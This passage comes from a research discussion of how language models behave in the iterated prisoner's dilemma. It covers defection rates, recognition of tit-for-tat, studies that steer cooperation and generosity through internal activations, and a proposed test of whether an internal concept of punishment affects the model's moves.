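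The larger mistake is to stay in mutual defection. A player who keeps defecting from that point can expect 3.33 more points, while one who returns to cooperation can expect 7, with 0 in the next round and 3 in every later one. Yet the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in rounds 1 to 10 to 0.73 in rounds 21 to 30.

The model may have lacked evidence that it could escape mutual defection. After ten rounds of it, the visible history would look the same whether the opponent was playing tit-for-tat or always defecting, and the model increasingly represented its opponent as a constant defector. It could have tested this by cooperating once, which would lose it 1 point if the opponent always defects. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat exceeds about 22%.

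The best behavioural sign of anticipation is that the model cooperated more in rounds where it correctly identified tit-for-tat, as a model that expects retaliation should. But it identified tit-for-tat in only 51% of rounds, and its average probability of cooperating was 35%. Its probability of cooperating in the rounds where it identified its opponent therefore averaged at most about 68%, and that maximum assumes it never cooperated in the others. Recent cooperation could also explain the link, because it makes tit-for-tat easier to recognise and gives the model something to reciprocate.

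### Removing or adding the concept of punishment

No published experiment has removed or added the concept of punishment in a model during a game to see whether the model defects more or less, so nobody knows whether the words found by the lens affect the model's moves or merely accompany its reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave removing concepts to future work.

Researchers have made similar changes to other concepts. Gong and colleagues used questions that a model could answer only by way of an unstated idea, then replaced that idea's representation in the model's internal activity with another. Across five models, the answer that matched the inserted idea entered the top ten candidates in 28 to 61% of trials, compared with 2 to 5% when they added a random change of the same size. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos moved Llama-3-8B's probability of cooperating from zero to 92.5% by setting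 one component of its activity in a single layer to different values.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, came closest to changing an expectation of punishment. They adjusted the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B, another small model, much as Zhang and colleagues had done to make Llama 3.1 8B more generous. Adding altruism raised Qwen's average gift in the dictator game from 15 dollars out of 100 to as much as 55. They also isolated the expectation that another player would be forgiving. Adding that expectation changed the model's predictions of the other player's actions more than adding its own tendency to forgive did.

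Those tests used single-decision games and measured the model's predictions, not whether it then treated the other player differently. Sun and Zhang also found that in some games, adding forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but choose less forgiving moves. A test of punishment would therefore have to count defections, because more talk about retaliation would not show that the model was defecting less.

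*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, lists three requirements for linking an internal feature to a concept that are easy to apply here. If an internal concept of punishment restrains the model when the prompt describes a partner that follows grim trigger, removing the concept should increase defection and strengthening it should reduce defection. Removing it should make little difference when the prompt describes a partner that cannot retaliate, and a random change of the same size should have little effect with either partner. The 14-billion-parameter model would be a poor subject because it already defected in most rounds, so removing the concept could not increase defection much. A model that reliably cooperates under threat of punishment and defects otherwise would give a clearer result.
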